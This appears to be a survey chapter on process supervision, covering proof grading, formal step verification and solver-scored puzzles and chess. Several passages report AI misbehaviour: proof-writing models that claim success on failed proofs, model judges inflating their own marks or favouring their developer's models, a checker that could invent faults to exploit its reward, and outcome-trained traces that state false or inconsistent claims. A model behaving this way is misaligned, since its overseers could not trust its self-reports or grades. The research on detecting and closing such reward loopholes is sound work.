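Recent competition problems still leave small models room to improve through reinforcement learning. After process-aware training, the 14-billion-parameter model in *PRIME* scored 91.2% on MATH500, 37.1% on AIME 2024, 30.7% on AIME 2025 and 18.6% on Beyond-AIME, a harder set in the same style. The strongest models of late 2026 are so far ahead that an experimenter should not count on any published set of answer-checked problems to show differences between them, and would need to measure how much room for improvement a set leaves before choosing it.

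Reasoning traces may have room to improve even where final answers do not, but this also depends on the problems. Even with 2024 models, only 3.5% of the correct GSM8K answers in *ProcessBench* had a wrong step behind them, so there is little left to correct in either the answers or the reasoning. Correct answers to olympiad problems had wrong steps much more often, but finding them took annotators with doctoral training, who needed reference solutions. Annotators still failed to agree on about 30% of solutions across the benchmark.

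## Mathematical proof, in prose and in formal languages

A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion, so an attempt can only be judged by its steps, not by its final answer. Mathematicians write most proofs in prose, for readers who decide whether each step is convincing. They can also write proofs in a formal language, whose rules are exact enough for a program to check every step, but much less reasoning can be written this way. Prose proofs are closer to the work that Ought wanted to supervise, because checking them takes judgement and there may be no reference solution.

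### Grading proofs by hand

In early 2025, the leading models could match top human competitors in contests that mark only a final answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested whether they could also write proofs. The researchers gave eleven models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release, and each model attempted every problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them graded each problem, marking the proofs out of 7. The olympiad publishes no standard solutions or marking schemes, so the researchers first had to compile their own.

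The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. It was released after the problems, so its training data may have included solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models released earlier, averaged 10.3. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less.

Some of the failures look like side effects of training on final answers. Models often found a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which is a reasonable way to find a number but doesn't prove anything. Models also learn to put a final answer in a box, where a grading program can find it. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number met a problem's conditions, but then boxed only the number 2. The models also claimed success almost every time, whereas human competitors usually know when they have failed.

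Petrov and colleagues then gave the proofs to three model judges, along with the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. One judge, o3-mini, gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the human graders gave them 0.9. Claude 3.7's marks were about as inflated. The third judge, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer, by 41%. A model trained with o3-mini as its judge could have earned nearly half marks for proofs that deserved almost none.

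Human graders were more accurate but slow. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in June 2025 that nobody could hire enough people to grade olympiad proofs for reinforcement learning. The next month, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote prose solutions to the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and three former medallists graded them at 35 out of 42. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained the model.

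### Checking every step of an olympiad proof

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do the graders' work one step at a time. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from ten recent olympiads, most of which had no short final answer to check against. Annotators from the data company Turing, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, labelled 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, with access to the official solutions. Labelling took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step.

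Pandit and colleagues labelled every step, including those after the first error. Under their strict rule, a step was also wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a lemma without stating or applying it properly. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct. A much smaller share of whole solutions was correct, because one wrong step makes a proof incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

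The researchers then ran 29 checkers on the same steps. The scores below combine accuracy on sound and faulty material as the F1 score in *ProcessBench* does.

| Checker | Judging every step (F1) | Finding the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
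| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Random guessing would score 50 in the first column. The weak checkers did worse because they accepted nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators caught this, but a 36-billion-parameter open model accepted the step.

The result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B matters most for process supervision, because this model is a trained PRM that scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. It was trained on problems with known answers, and part of its training signal was whether a step could lead to the correct answer. That signal has no clear meaning for a proof. The type of problem may not explain the whole drop, because the solutions in *Hard2Verify* also came from stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to see.

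Checkers improved when they had more time to reason. GPT-OSS-120B's score on single steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over many quick judgements from a smaller model made almost no difference. The strongest checkers also improved when they gave a verdict on every step and the first rejected step was taken as the first error. This raised GPT-5 from 69.7 to 75.7, although several weaker checkers got worse.

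Pandit and colleagues found that the three models usually judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, and took this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a checker that accepts every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the correct steps, so its two rates are equal. A checker only has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones to do better.

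### Training a proof checker, and a checker for the checker

The models in *Hard2Verify* were mostly general-purpose models given a prompt. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to check proofs, then used it to train a model that writes them.

Researchers collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or gaps, or 0 for a fundamental flaw. A model trained to check proofs was then given a problem, a proof and the marking rules, but no reference solution. It had to list the faults it found and give a score, and its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

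This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a checker can get full marks by predicting 0 and listing faults that do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the checker's fault lists, and trained a second model on those grades to predict whether the faults were real and justified the score. Multiplying the checker's reward by the second model's score at least partly closed the loophole. The average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the second model itself measured this quality.

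The model that writes proofs also had to assess its own work. If the checker gives a proof the score *s*, the writer gives it *s′*, and the written self-assessment gets a quality score *m*, then the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

A worthless proof scores 0 if the writer presents it as perfect and 0.24 if the writer accurately describes its faults. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. This scoring gives the writer a reason to admit failure, which the models in *Proof or Bluff?* almost never did.

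As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, and labelling its proofs took longer. The researchers replaced the experts with repeated checks. The checker analysed each proof many times, and whenever it reported a fault, several runs of the second model voted on whether the fault was real. If the votes confirmed enough of the analyses that gave a proof its lowest score, the proof got that score. If they confirmed no faults, it got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. The last two rounds of training used no new human labels, though the process still relied on the experts' earlier ones.

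The final model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds.

Experts graded the competition proofs, so these scores are independent of the checker used in training. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but this result is less convincing because the trained checker graded those proofs, and the model had been trained to satisfy it.

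*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that a trainer can reward sound reasoning in prose without reference answers. It is weaker evidence about process supervision in the strict sense, because the reward is a single score for the whole proof, as in the *PRIME* experiment, even though the checker identifies particular faults. Shao and colleagues did not train a version with separate rewards for steps.

### Research mathematics in late 2026

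The strongest models now have little room to improve on olympiad problems, and developers have moved on to research. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that without expert review it was hard to tell whether the proofs were correct. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced the company's new results on ten open problems. People wrote up these arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean, a formal language for proofs.

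On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Within a day it withdrew three for errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, and OpenAI revised 14 more. These 17 are only the manuscripts in which somebody had found a problem by then, so they are weak evidence of the true error rate.

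About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half of the results that no program has checked.

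Proof-writing models can therefore produce new mathematics faster than people can check it. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI has withheld it while five physicists decide what to do with it. Such problems would leave plenty of room for one training method to outperform another, but very few people would be able to measure the difference.

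### How a program checks a single step

Formal languages remove the need for expert graders. Let A mean that it is raining, B that the road is wet and C that the bus is late. Suppose that A is true, that A implies B, and that B implies C. A model has to decide whether C follows, and it writes two steps:

1. A implies B, and A is true, so B is true.
2. B is true, and A implies B, so C is true.

Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, can check each step by looking for a counterexample. It takes the premises that the step cites, adds the negation of the conclusion, and searches for a way to make them all true at once. If there is none, the step is valid. The formulas below use the fact that "A implies B" means the same as "not A, or B".

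| Step | Premises with the conclusion negated | Can all of it be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B | No | Valid |
| 2 | B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C | Yes, if B is true and C is false | Invalid |

In the first formula, A is true and B is false, which makes "not A, or B" false. In the second, nothing connects C to the other letters, so C can be false.

The example comes from *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method called FoVer. In step 2, the model cited "A implies B" when it needed "B implies C". The final answer is still right, because C follows from the original premises, so this is a false positive solution. Z3 detects the error without using the final answer.

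Isabelle, a *proof assistant*, handles richer mathematics. It normally reads a whole proof and stops at the first error, so it doesn't check later steps. Kamoi and colleagues avoided this by using the keyword "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof. For each step, they put "sorry" on all the others and ran Isabelle to see whether that step passed. Each label therefore indicates whether a step is valid, assuming the earlier ones are.

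A proof assistant accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. If the reward depends on that acceptance, outcome supervision already rejects any proof with an invalid step, and step labels add only the location of the error. Formal proving is therefore a poor domain for testing whether process supervision reduces false positives. It is more useful as a source of accurate step labels, which might improve a process reward model for proofs in ordinary prose.

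### Formal labels and informal tasks

Kamoi and colleagues tested this with FoVer-40K, a dataset of 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. For the first 20,000, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote derivations for formal logic puzzles, and Z3 labelled the steps. For the rest, Qwen translated grade-school word problems into Isabelle statements and tried to prove them, and Isabelle labelled the steps. The researchers discarded anything with invalid syntax before labelling.

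The labels took little compute to produce. Without any graphics processors, Z3 took less than ten minutes for all the logic data, and Isabelle took about three seconds per step. The errors also arose naturally, as the models tried to solve the problems.

The researchers then trained each of the two models to write "correct" or "incorrect" after a step. The training took about an hour on four graphics processors. The probability of "correct" is the step's score. They scored each whole solution by its lowest-scoring step and kept the best of seven. They compared each trained PRM with the same model before this training, given only a prompt describing the task.

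| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | FoVer, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic in prose (2 sets) | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics in prose (4 sets) | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Whether one text implies another (2 sets) | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Academic questions without mathematics | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Schedules, shuffled objects and word sorting | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |
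| Ranking right steps above wrong ones, *ProcessBench* | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |

The first five rows give the share of correct answers among the selected solutions. The last row gives the chance, in percent, that the PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 50.

The last row is the best evidence for transfer. After training on formal logic and grade-school proofs, both models became much better at recognising errors in prose mathematics, up to olympiad level. The gains in selection were smaller, and although they were statistically significant for both models in mathematics, they were significant only for Llama on the tasks least like the training data. The evidence for the paper's claim that formal training improves a PRM on very different tasks therefore comes mostly from one base model.

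Part of the improvement may also come from practice with the format. The untrained models had never had to judge steps by writing one word after each, so almost any training on that task might have helped. PRMs that other researchers trained on mathematical solutions are a partial control, because they had similar practice. FoVer did better on average than these PRMs on the schedules, shuffled objects and word sorting with both base models, so the content of its data probably mattered too.

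Training helped on a puzzle about when Sarah could have visited an art show. A witness had seen her at the office from 11am to 2pm, but a solution chose those same hours for the visit. The untrained Llama gave this step 0.94 and the trained one gave it 0.06. Training could also make the PRM too strict. In a problem that asked for a whole number between 4.2 and 5.444…, the score for one step fell from 1.00 to 0.68, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which doesn't affect the answer.

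### Errors made to order

Unlike Kamoi and colleagues, who collected mistakes that models made, Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, inserted the mistakes themselves, so they knew where each trace first went wrong. They generated a correct chain of symbolic reasoning and changed one step, for example by applying a rule in the wrong direction. For most types of error, a program then confirmed that the new conclusion did not follow from the earlier steps. They recomputed the rest of the chain as if the false conclusion were true, then translated both chains into prose with the same names and setting so that a PRM could not distinguish them by style.

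Training a PRM on these pairs made it better at selecting solutions on logic and general reasoning tests. When it chose the best of eight solutions, the average score rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. But a Qwen model that other researchers had adapted to mathematics reached 61.0% on the same tests, so the symbolic data may have contributed little to the gain for Qwen 2.5 7B.

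Transfer to mathematics was weak. On *ProcessBench*, the average F1 for finding the first error rose from 4.1 for the untrained Llama to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The steady rise suggests that the PRM learned something relevant to mathematics, but 19.2 is a very low score. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on human labels, starting from a different base model, and it scored 56.5.

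This result looks much worse than FoVer's on the same benchmark, but the two papers used different measures. Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained baseline in both, scored 67.4 on one measure and 4.1 on the other. Ranking steps is easier than finding the first error, which requires a good cut-off between right and wrong and a correct verdict on every step up to the mistake. Chi and Wang saw the same gap when they tested larger models on 100 of their own traces. GPT-5 judged 86.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of the traces. A PRM can therefore be quite good at comparing steps and still be unable to find where a solution first went wrong.

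The synthetic errors may also be too unlike real ones. Chi and Wang drew them from a fixed set of templates, which they acknowledge may not cover the mistakes models make in open-ended reasoning.

### What a formal check leaves open

A valid step may be useless. In one FoVer-40K example, Llama 3.1 8B has to prove or disprove "not B" from a list of facts. Its first step copies fact 7, and Z3 labels this correct. Its second step derives "not B" from a fact about something else, called BA, and Z3 rejects it. Fact 14 would have given the conclusion immediately. A model rewarded only for its share of valid steps could earn the maximum reward by just copying facts, so a trainer would also need to reward progress.

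Checking steps one at a time can also miss faults in how they fit together. Suppose a proof of A includes the line "assume A" and then concludes A. Every step is valid given the one before, but the proof is circular. Kamoi and colleagues avoided this by leaving out problems that involve temporary assumptions, such as proofs by contradiction. They suggest that checking the whole proof could catch these faults.

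Making sure that a formal statement means what its author intended is harder. Another example from FoVer-40K began as a word problem about two people's ages. Jorge was 16 in 2005, Simon is 24 years older, and the problem asks for Simon's age in 2010, which is 45. The model that translated this into Isabelle added (2010 − 2022 + 2005) to Simon's current age, which makes him more than 2,000 years old, and then tried to prove that he was 50. Isabelle labelled the steps of the attempted proof correctly. The mistranslation probably does little harm to a PRM, which can learn what follows from a premise even when the premise is absurd. Such an error would matter much more if someone took a formal proof as evidence that the original problem had been solved.

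The same difficulty affects research. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but the Lean check is no evidence that the steps in the written proof are sound. A trainer who scored prose by translating it into Lean would face the same risk at every step, because the score would be reliable for the prose only if the translation was faithful.

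A formal check also cannot show whether a result is new or whether its sources are properly credited. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from OpenAI's August announcement, both of which had Lean proofs, used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

Finally, most reasoning has no formal version. Even in mathematics, more than half of the main results from October still lacked a formal proof in late November, although OpenAI's model could write Lean. Outside mathematics, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points to creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions by AI agents. These can have several good outcomes, and the best one may depend on context, people's preferences or consequences that appear much later.

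## Games and puzzles with exact solvers

Unlike most reasoning tasks, board games and logic puzzles have complete rules, so a program can check whether any move is legal, and for many games it can also determine which moves are good. Language models aren't needed to solve puzzles such as Sudoku, but researchers train them on these tasks because every step can be scored easily, without human labels, rollouts or model judges.

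### Why researchers choose games

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, made an early case for puzzles. They wanted to see how traces change as problems get harder, but mathematics tests differ in more than difficulty. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better, perhaps because the models had already seen some of the 2024 problems. Shojaee and colleagues therefore switched to four puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. A simulator checked every move. (The models they tested failed on the larger puzzles, but much stronger models have since replaced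 them.)

Programs can also produce new puzzles on demand. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 puzzle generators, each with its own answer checker and difficulty settings. The supply of training problems is practically unlimited, and a model cannot have memorised them. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) instead collects 62,231 existing puzzles of 94 kinds from a Japanese online community. Its members consider it bad manners to post solutions, so few solutions should have ended up in training data. A solver confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution, and after any move a program can identify any broken rule and the cells involved.

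Models still had plenty of room to improve on these puzzles in early 2026. The best of 51 models, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 27.3% of a 300-puzzle test set in a single response. On a smaller set of 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 went from 20.2% to 56.0% when it could make moves one at a time and consult the checker. Newer models have probably improved on this, but a researcher with a generator can always make the puzzles bigger. Bigger puzzles are not necessarily harder, though. Waugh found that the number of moves in the solution explained only about 9% of the variation in difficulty, while a measure of how far the solution could be compressed explained about 39%.

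### Legal moves, correct moves and best moves

An exact checker gives exact results only for the property it tests, and games offer several properties to test. The Sudoku checker in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) rejects a step only if it changes a number that was already there or repeats a number in a row, column or block.

A step can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose a row needs a 3 and a 7, and either would fit in its first blank without a repeat. If the solution has a 7 in that cell, writing 3 makes the puzzle unsolvable, and the player may not find out until many steps later. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses 4 × 4 Sudoku for this reason, to train a model to return to an earlier grid when a plausible step has made the puzzle unsolvable. To reject the 3 immediately, a checker needs the solution as well as the rules.

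Some puzzles also have a shortest solution, so a step can be legal and harmless but wasteful. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses 10,817 puzzles that a search program had solved, and separately scores whether moves are legal, whether they reach the goal and how close the solution is to the shortest one. Shojaee and colleagues graded Tower of Hanoi solutions only on whether the moves were legal and reached the goal, so a model could repeatedly move the smallest disk back and forth before solving the puzzle without lowering its score.

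### Rewarding only new deductions

Wasted steps matter more in training, because a model rewarded for valid steps could just copy facts. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* by rewarding a step only if it adds something.

The study used three kinds of logic problem: Zebra puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house and what they own; puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie; and analytical questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model first translates the clues into formal constraints. It then writes steps that each pair a sentence of explanation with a formal statement, and gives its solution. The Z3 solver checks the formal statements.

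A step is *valid* if it follows from the clues and the general rules of the puzzle. A valid step is *novel* if it does not restate a clue and does not follow from the earlier steps and the general rules. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat live in three houses in a row, one in each. The clues are that Ann lives in house 1 and Bob lives immediately to her right.

| Step | Valid? | Novel? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
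| Ann lives in house 1 | Yes | No | It restates a clue |
| Bob lives in house 2 | Yes | Yes | It needs the second clue |
| Bob does not live in house 3 | Yes | No | It follows from the step before |
| Cat lives in house 3 | Yes | No | It follows from the earlier steps by elimination |

The last row shows a weakness of the definition. Placing Cat finishes the puzzle but earns no novelty credit because it needs no further clue.

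The reward combines process and outcome, but outcome still dominates. Correctness of the final answer has a weight of 0.60, and usable formatting adds at most 0.25. Novel steps (0.40) and agreement between the steps and the answer (0.30) also add to the reward, while contradictions subtract 0.15. These last three terms count half if the answer is wrong. If every component runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with ideal steps receives at most 0.60, while a right answer with no credit for its steps receives 0.85.

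| Zebra puzzles solved | Outcome reward only | Step rewards without novelty | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

The outcome column gives the better of two versions with different prompts. The full reward beat that version for all four models, and also on the LSAT questions (by 5 to 11 points) and the knights-and-knaves puzzles (by 8 to 16). Without the novelty term, three of the four models did worse on Zebra puzzles than with no step rewards. Without that term, the 4-billion-parameter model also averaged 49 steps on puzzles it failed, compared with 9 under the full reward.

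As with formal proofs, the translation has to be faithful, because Z3 checks the steps against the model's own version of the clues. If a mistranslated puzzle still has a unique solution, only the final answer will reveal the mistake.

### Checking claims about chess positions

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) uses chess to study how outcome training affects the reasoning in a trace. The model receives a position and a list of legal moves, writes a trace, and names the best move. The "outcome" is that move, not the result of a game.

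A program cannot easily score free-form chess commentary, so the researchers first taught the model a fixed format. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 traces built from positions that Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine, had already analysed. Each trace covers three candidate moves. For each candidate, it states whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces checkmate. It also gives the resulting advantage in pawns, the player's chance of winning and the probable continuation. The trace ends with the move that has the best chance of winning. These claims always appear in the same wording, so a program can extract them by matching patterns.

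The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on chess puzzles, which are positions where one move is much better than the others. The reward combined scores for format, the quality of the chosen move, and the claims in the trace.

The program scores seven kinds of claim. A claim about a capture or a check is either right or wrong. A stated chance of winning scores 1 if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, and the score then falls linearly to zero at a difference of 10 points. If Stockfish gives 87% and the model writes 84%, the claim scores about 0.71. The predicted continuation scores more for matching Stockfish's early moves than its later ones. The seventh test, for consistency, requires the chosen move to have the highest stated chance of winning.

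Some of these claims are far harder to get right than others. With fixed weights, a model might collect the easy marks and neglect the rest. Kim and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights throughout training. If $\mu_k$ is a running average of the model's score on claims of kind $k$, the weight on that kind is

$$w_k \propto \exp\left(\frac{1-\mu_k}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour the weakest kinds, and no weight may fall below a minimum. All seven kinds started at about 0.14. The model soon learned to recognise checks, and their weight fell to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 training steps. The weight on continuations, the hardest kind, reached 0.24 by the end.

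| | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| Format training only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Then outcome reward | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
| Then outcome and step rewards | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| **R1-Distill-Llama-8B** | | | |
| Format training only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| Then outcome reward | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.312 |
| Then outcome and step rewards | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.985 |

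The win-rate error is the average gap between the stated chance of winning and Stockfish's estimate, so 0.310 means 31 percentage points. Outcome training more than doubled the share of best moves found but made both measures of reasoning worse. Adding step rewards kept that gain and left the reasoning better than it was before reinforcement learning.

Some of the damage may be missing claims rather than false ones. The evaluation counts a missing win rate as an error of 1.0, or 100 points. In a smaller Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, outcome training raised the error to 1.0 and cut consistency to zero, probably because the model had stopped stating win rates altogether. The outcome reward gave no credit for stating them. Both missing and false claims make the reasoning harder to inspect, but missing ones are easier to notice.

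The repaired traces are also far from good chess analysis. Their win rates are still wrong by 22 points on average, and the training score for continuations never reached 0.05. Near-perfect consistency doesn't prove that a model uses the win rates to choose its move, because it could choose the move first and then give it the highest win rate. Kim and colleagues found some evidence against this. When they altered the ranking of win rates in a trace, the step-trained model changed its final move in 94% of positions, compared with 42% for the outcome-trained model.

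Stockfish can check captures and checks exactly because they follow from the rules, but it only estimates win rates, so the scoring allows a small tolerance for them. The researchers ran Stockfish on all the positions in advance, so step rewards added only about 3% to training time. They also tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which added about 25%. Two other models rated the traces from training with this judge lower than those from training with the Stockfish-based reward. The judge seemed to reward text that sounded like careful thought, whether or not the claims were true.

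Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The program checked whether each written calculation was correct and whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion.

| | Correct answers | True calculations | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format training only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Then outcome reward | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Then outcome and step rewards | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

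According to the paper's abstract, outcome training made the arithmetic worse, but in this experiment the arithmetic improved slightly, and it got worse (from 0.669 to 0.618) in a version of the same model without prior training in reasoning. Consistency clearly fell in both versions. As in the chess experiment, step rewards changed the traces greatly while hardly affecting the number of right answers, although the program could not check whether a true calculation was the right one for the problem.

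### Scoring every move with a solver

Each problem in the chess experiment ends after one move. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to play games that take many moves, and used a solver to score each move. They chose Sudoku, Minesweeper and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them.

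| Game | +1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | The first move of any shortest solution | Any other legal move | An illegal or unreadable move |
| Sudoku | The correct digit in a cell with only one candidate or, if there is none, in a cell with the fewest | The correct digit in any other cell | A wrong digit or an unreadable move |
| Minesweeper | Opening a certainly safe cell or flagging a certain mine or, if neither is possible, opening a cell with the lowest risk | Any other legal move | An illegal or unreadable move |

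The middle score covers moves of very different quality. In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner can make the room unsolvable, but it scores 0, the same as a harmless detour. A wrong digit in Sudoku also makes the puzzle unsolvable, but it scores −1.

Minesweeper is the most interesting of the three because the right step can lose the game. The player has to open every cell that does not hide a mine, and the number in an opened cell counts the mines in the cells it touches. Consider a board with a single row of seven cells, two of them already open:

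The five lettered cells are hidden and contain two mines. The first "1" touches A and B, so exactly one of them is a mine. The second touches B and C, so exactly one of those is a mine. If B is a mine, A and C are safe and the other mine is at D or E. If B is safe, A and C must both be mines. This leaves three equally likely layouts: {B, D}, {B, E} and {A, C}.

B is a mine in two of the three layouts, and every other cell is a mine in one. No cell is certain either way, so the solver recommends a cell with the lowest risk, and a guess at A scores +1. That guess hits a mine one time in three, and outcome supervision would then count the game as a failure even though the step was right. It would also reward the bad guess at B the one time in three that B is safe.

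| First cell opened | Risk of a mine | Score | Chance of winning with best play afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | +1 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | +1 | 2/3 |
| D | 1/3 | +1 | 1/3 |
| E | 1/3 | +1 | 2/3 |

The last column shows a limit of this solver. Its score measures a move's immediate risk exactly but doesn't account for what the move will reveal, so D gets full marks although it is no more likely to win than B. If the player opens D safely, it shows a 1 in both remaining layouts, since either C or E is a mine, and the player has to guess again. Opening A, C or E safely leads to enough information to finish. When Yuan and colleagues let the solver play Minesweeper, it won 78.6% of games, and a solver that looked further ahead might win more.

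During training, the model writes four responses at each position. The solver scores the move in each one, and the algorithm compares each score with the average of the four, as GRPO does with whole solutions. The game then continues with one of the highest-scoring moves. Each move gets credit only for its own score, not for anything that happens later. After training, the model plays without the solver.

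### What the solver's scores added

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on each game. The Sokoban rooms were 7 × 7 with three boxes, the Sudoku grids had 40 blanks, and the Minesweeper boards were 5 × 5 with five mines.

| Share of games solved | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
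| Rollout estimates (VinePPO) | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Solver's scores | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

The solver's scores did best in all three games, and by a very large margin in Sudoku. Rollout estimates did worse than the outcome reward. Each estimate came from three continuations of a position, and a model that almost never wins will fail nearly all of them, so good and bad moves get similar estimates.

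These results do not conflict with the theorem that outcome supervision is nearly as good as process supervision. Games satisfy one of its conditions better than ordinary text does, because many sequences of moves lead to the same board and the model sees only the current board. But the theorem also requires data that often includes the positions a good player would reach, and a model that solves no Sudoku puzzles does not produce such data.

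The comparison is not entirely fair because the researchers did not match the total computation used by the two methods. Both began each update with 256 responses (four candidates in each of 64 games for the solver-scored model, and eight complete attempts at each of 32 games for the outcome-trained model), but the computation after the first move depended on how long the games lasted. The researchers also evaluated only one trained model per method and game, so the results do not show how much performance varies between training runs. Neither problem seems likely to explain the 50-point difference in Sudoku, but the smaller difference in Sokoban is less certain.

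The solver-scored method also changed how the model explored, since the game always continued with one of the best candidates. A simpler version without the groups of four solved 22.6% of the Sokoban rooms, so most of the improvement over the outcome reward probably came from the scores themselves. The accuracy of the scores also mattered, since success fell to 14.6% when the researchers randomly swapped the +1 and 0 labels for a fifth of legal moves.

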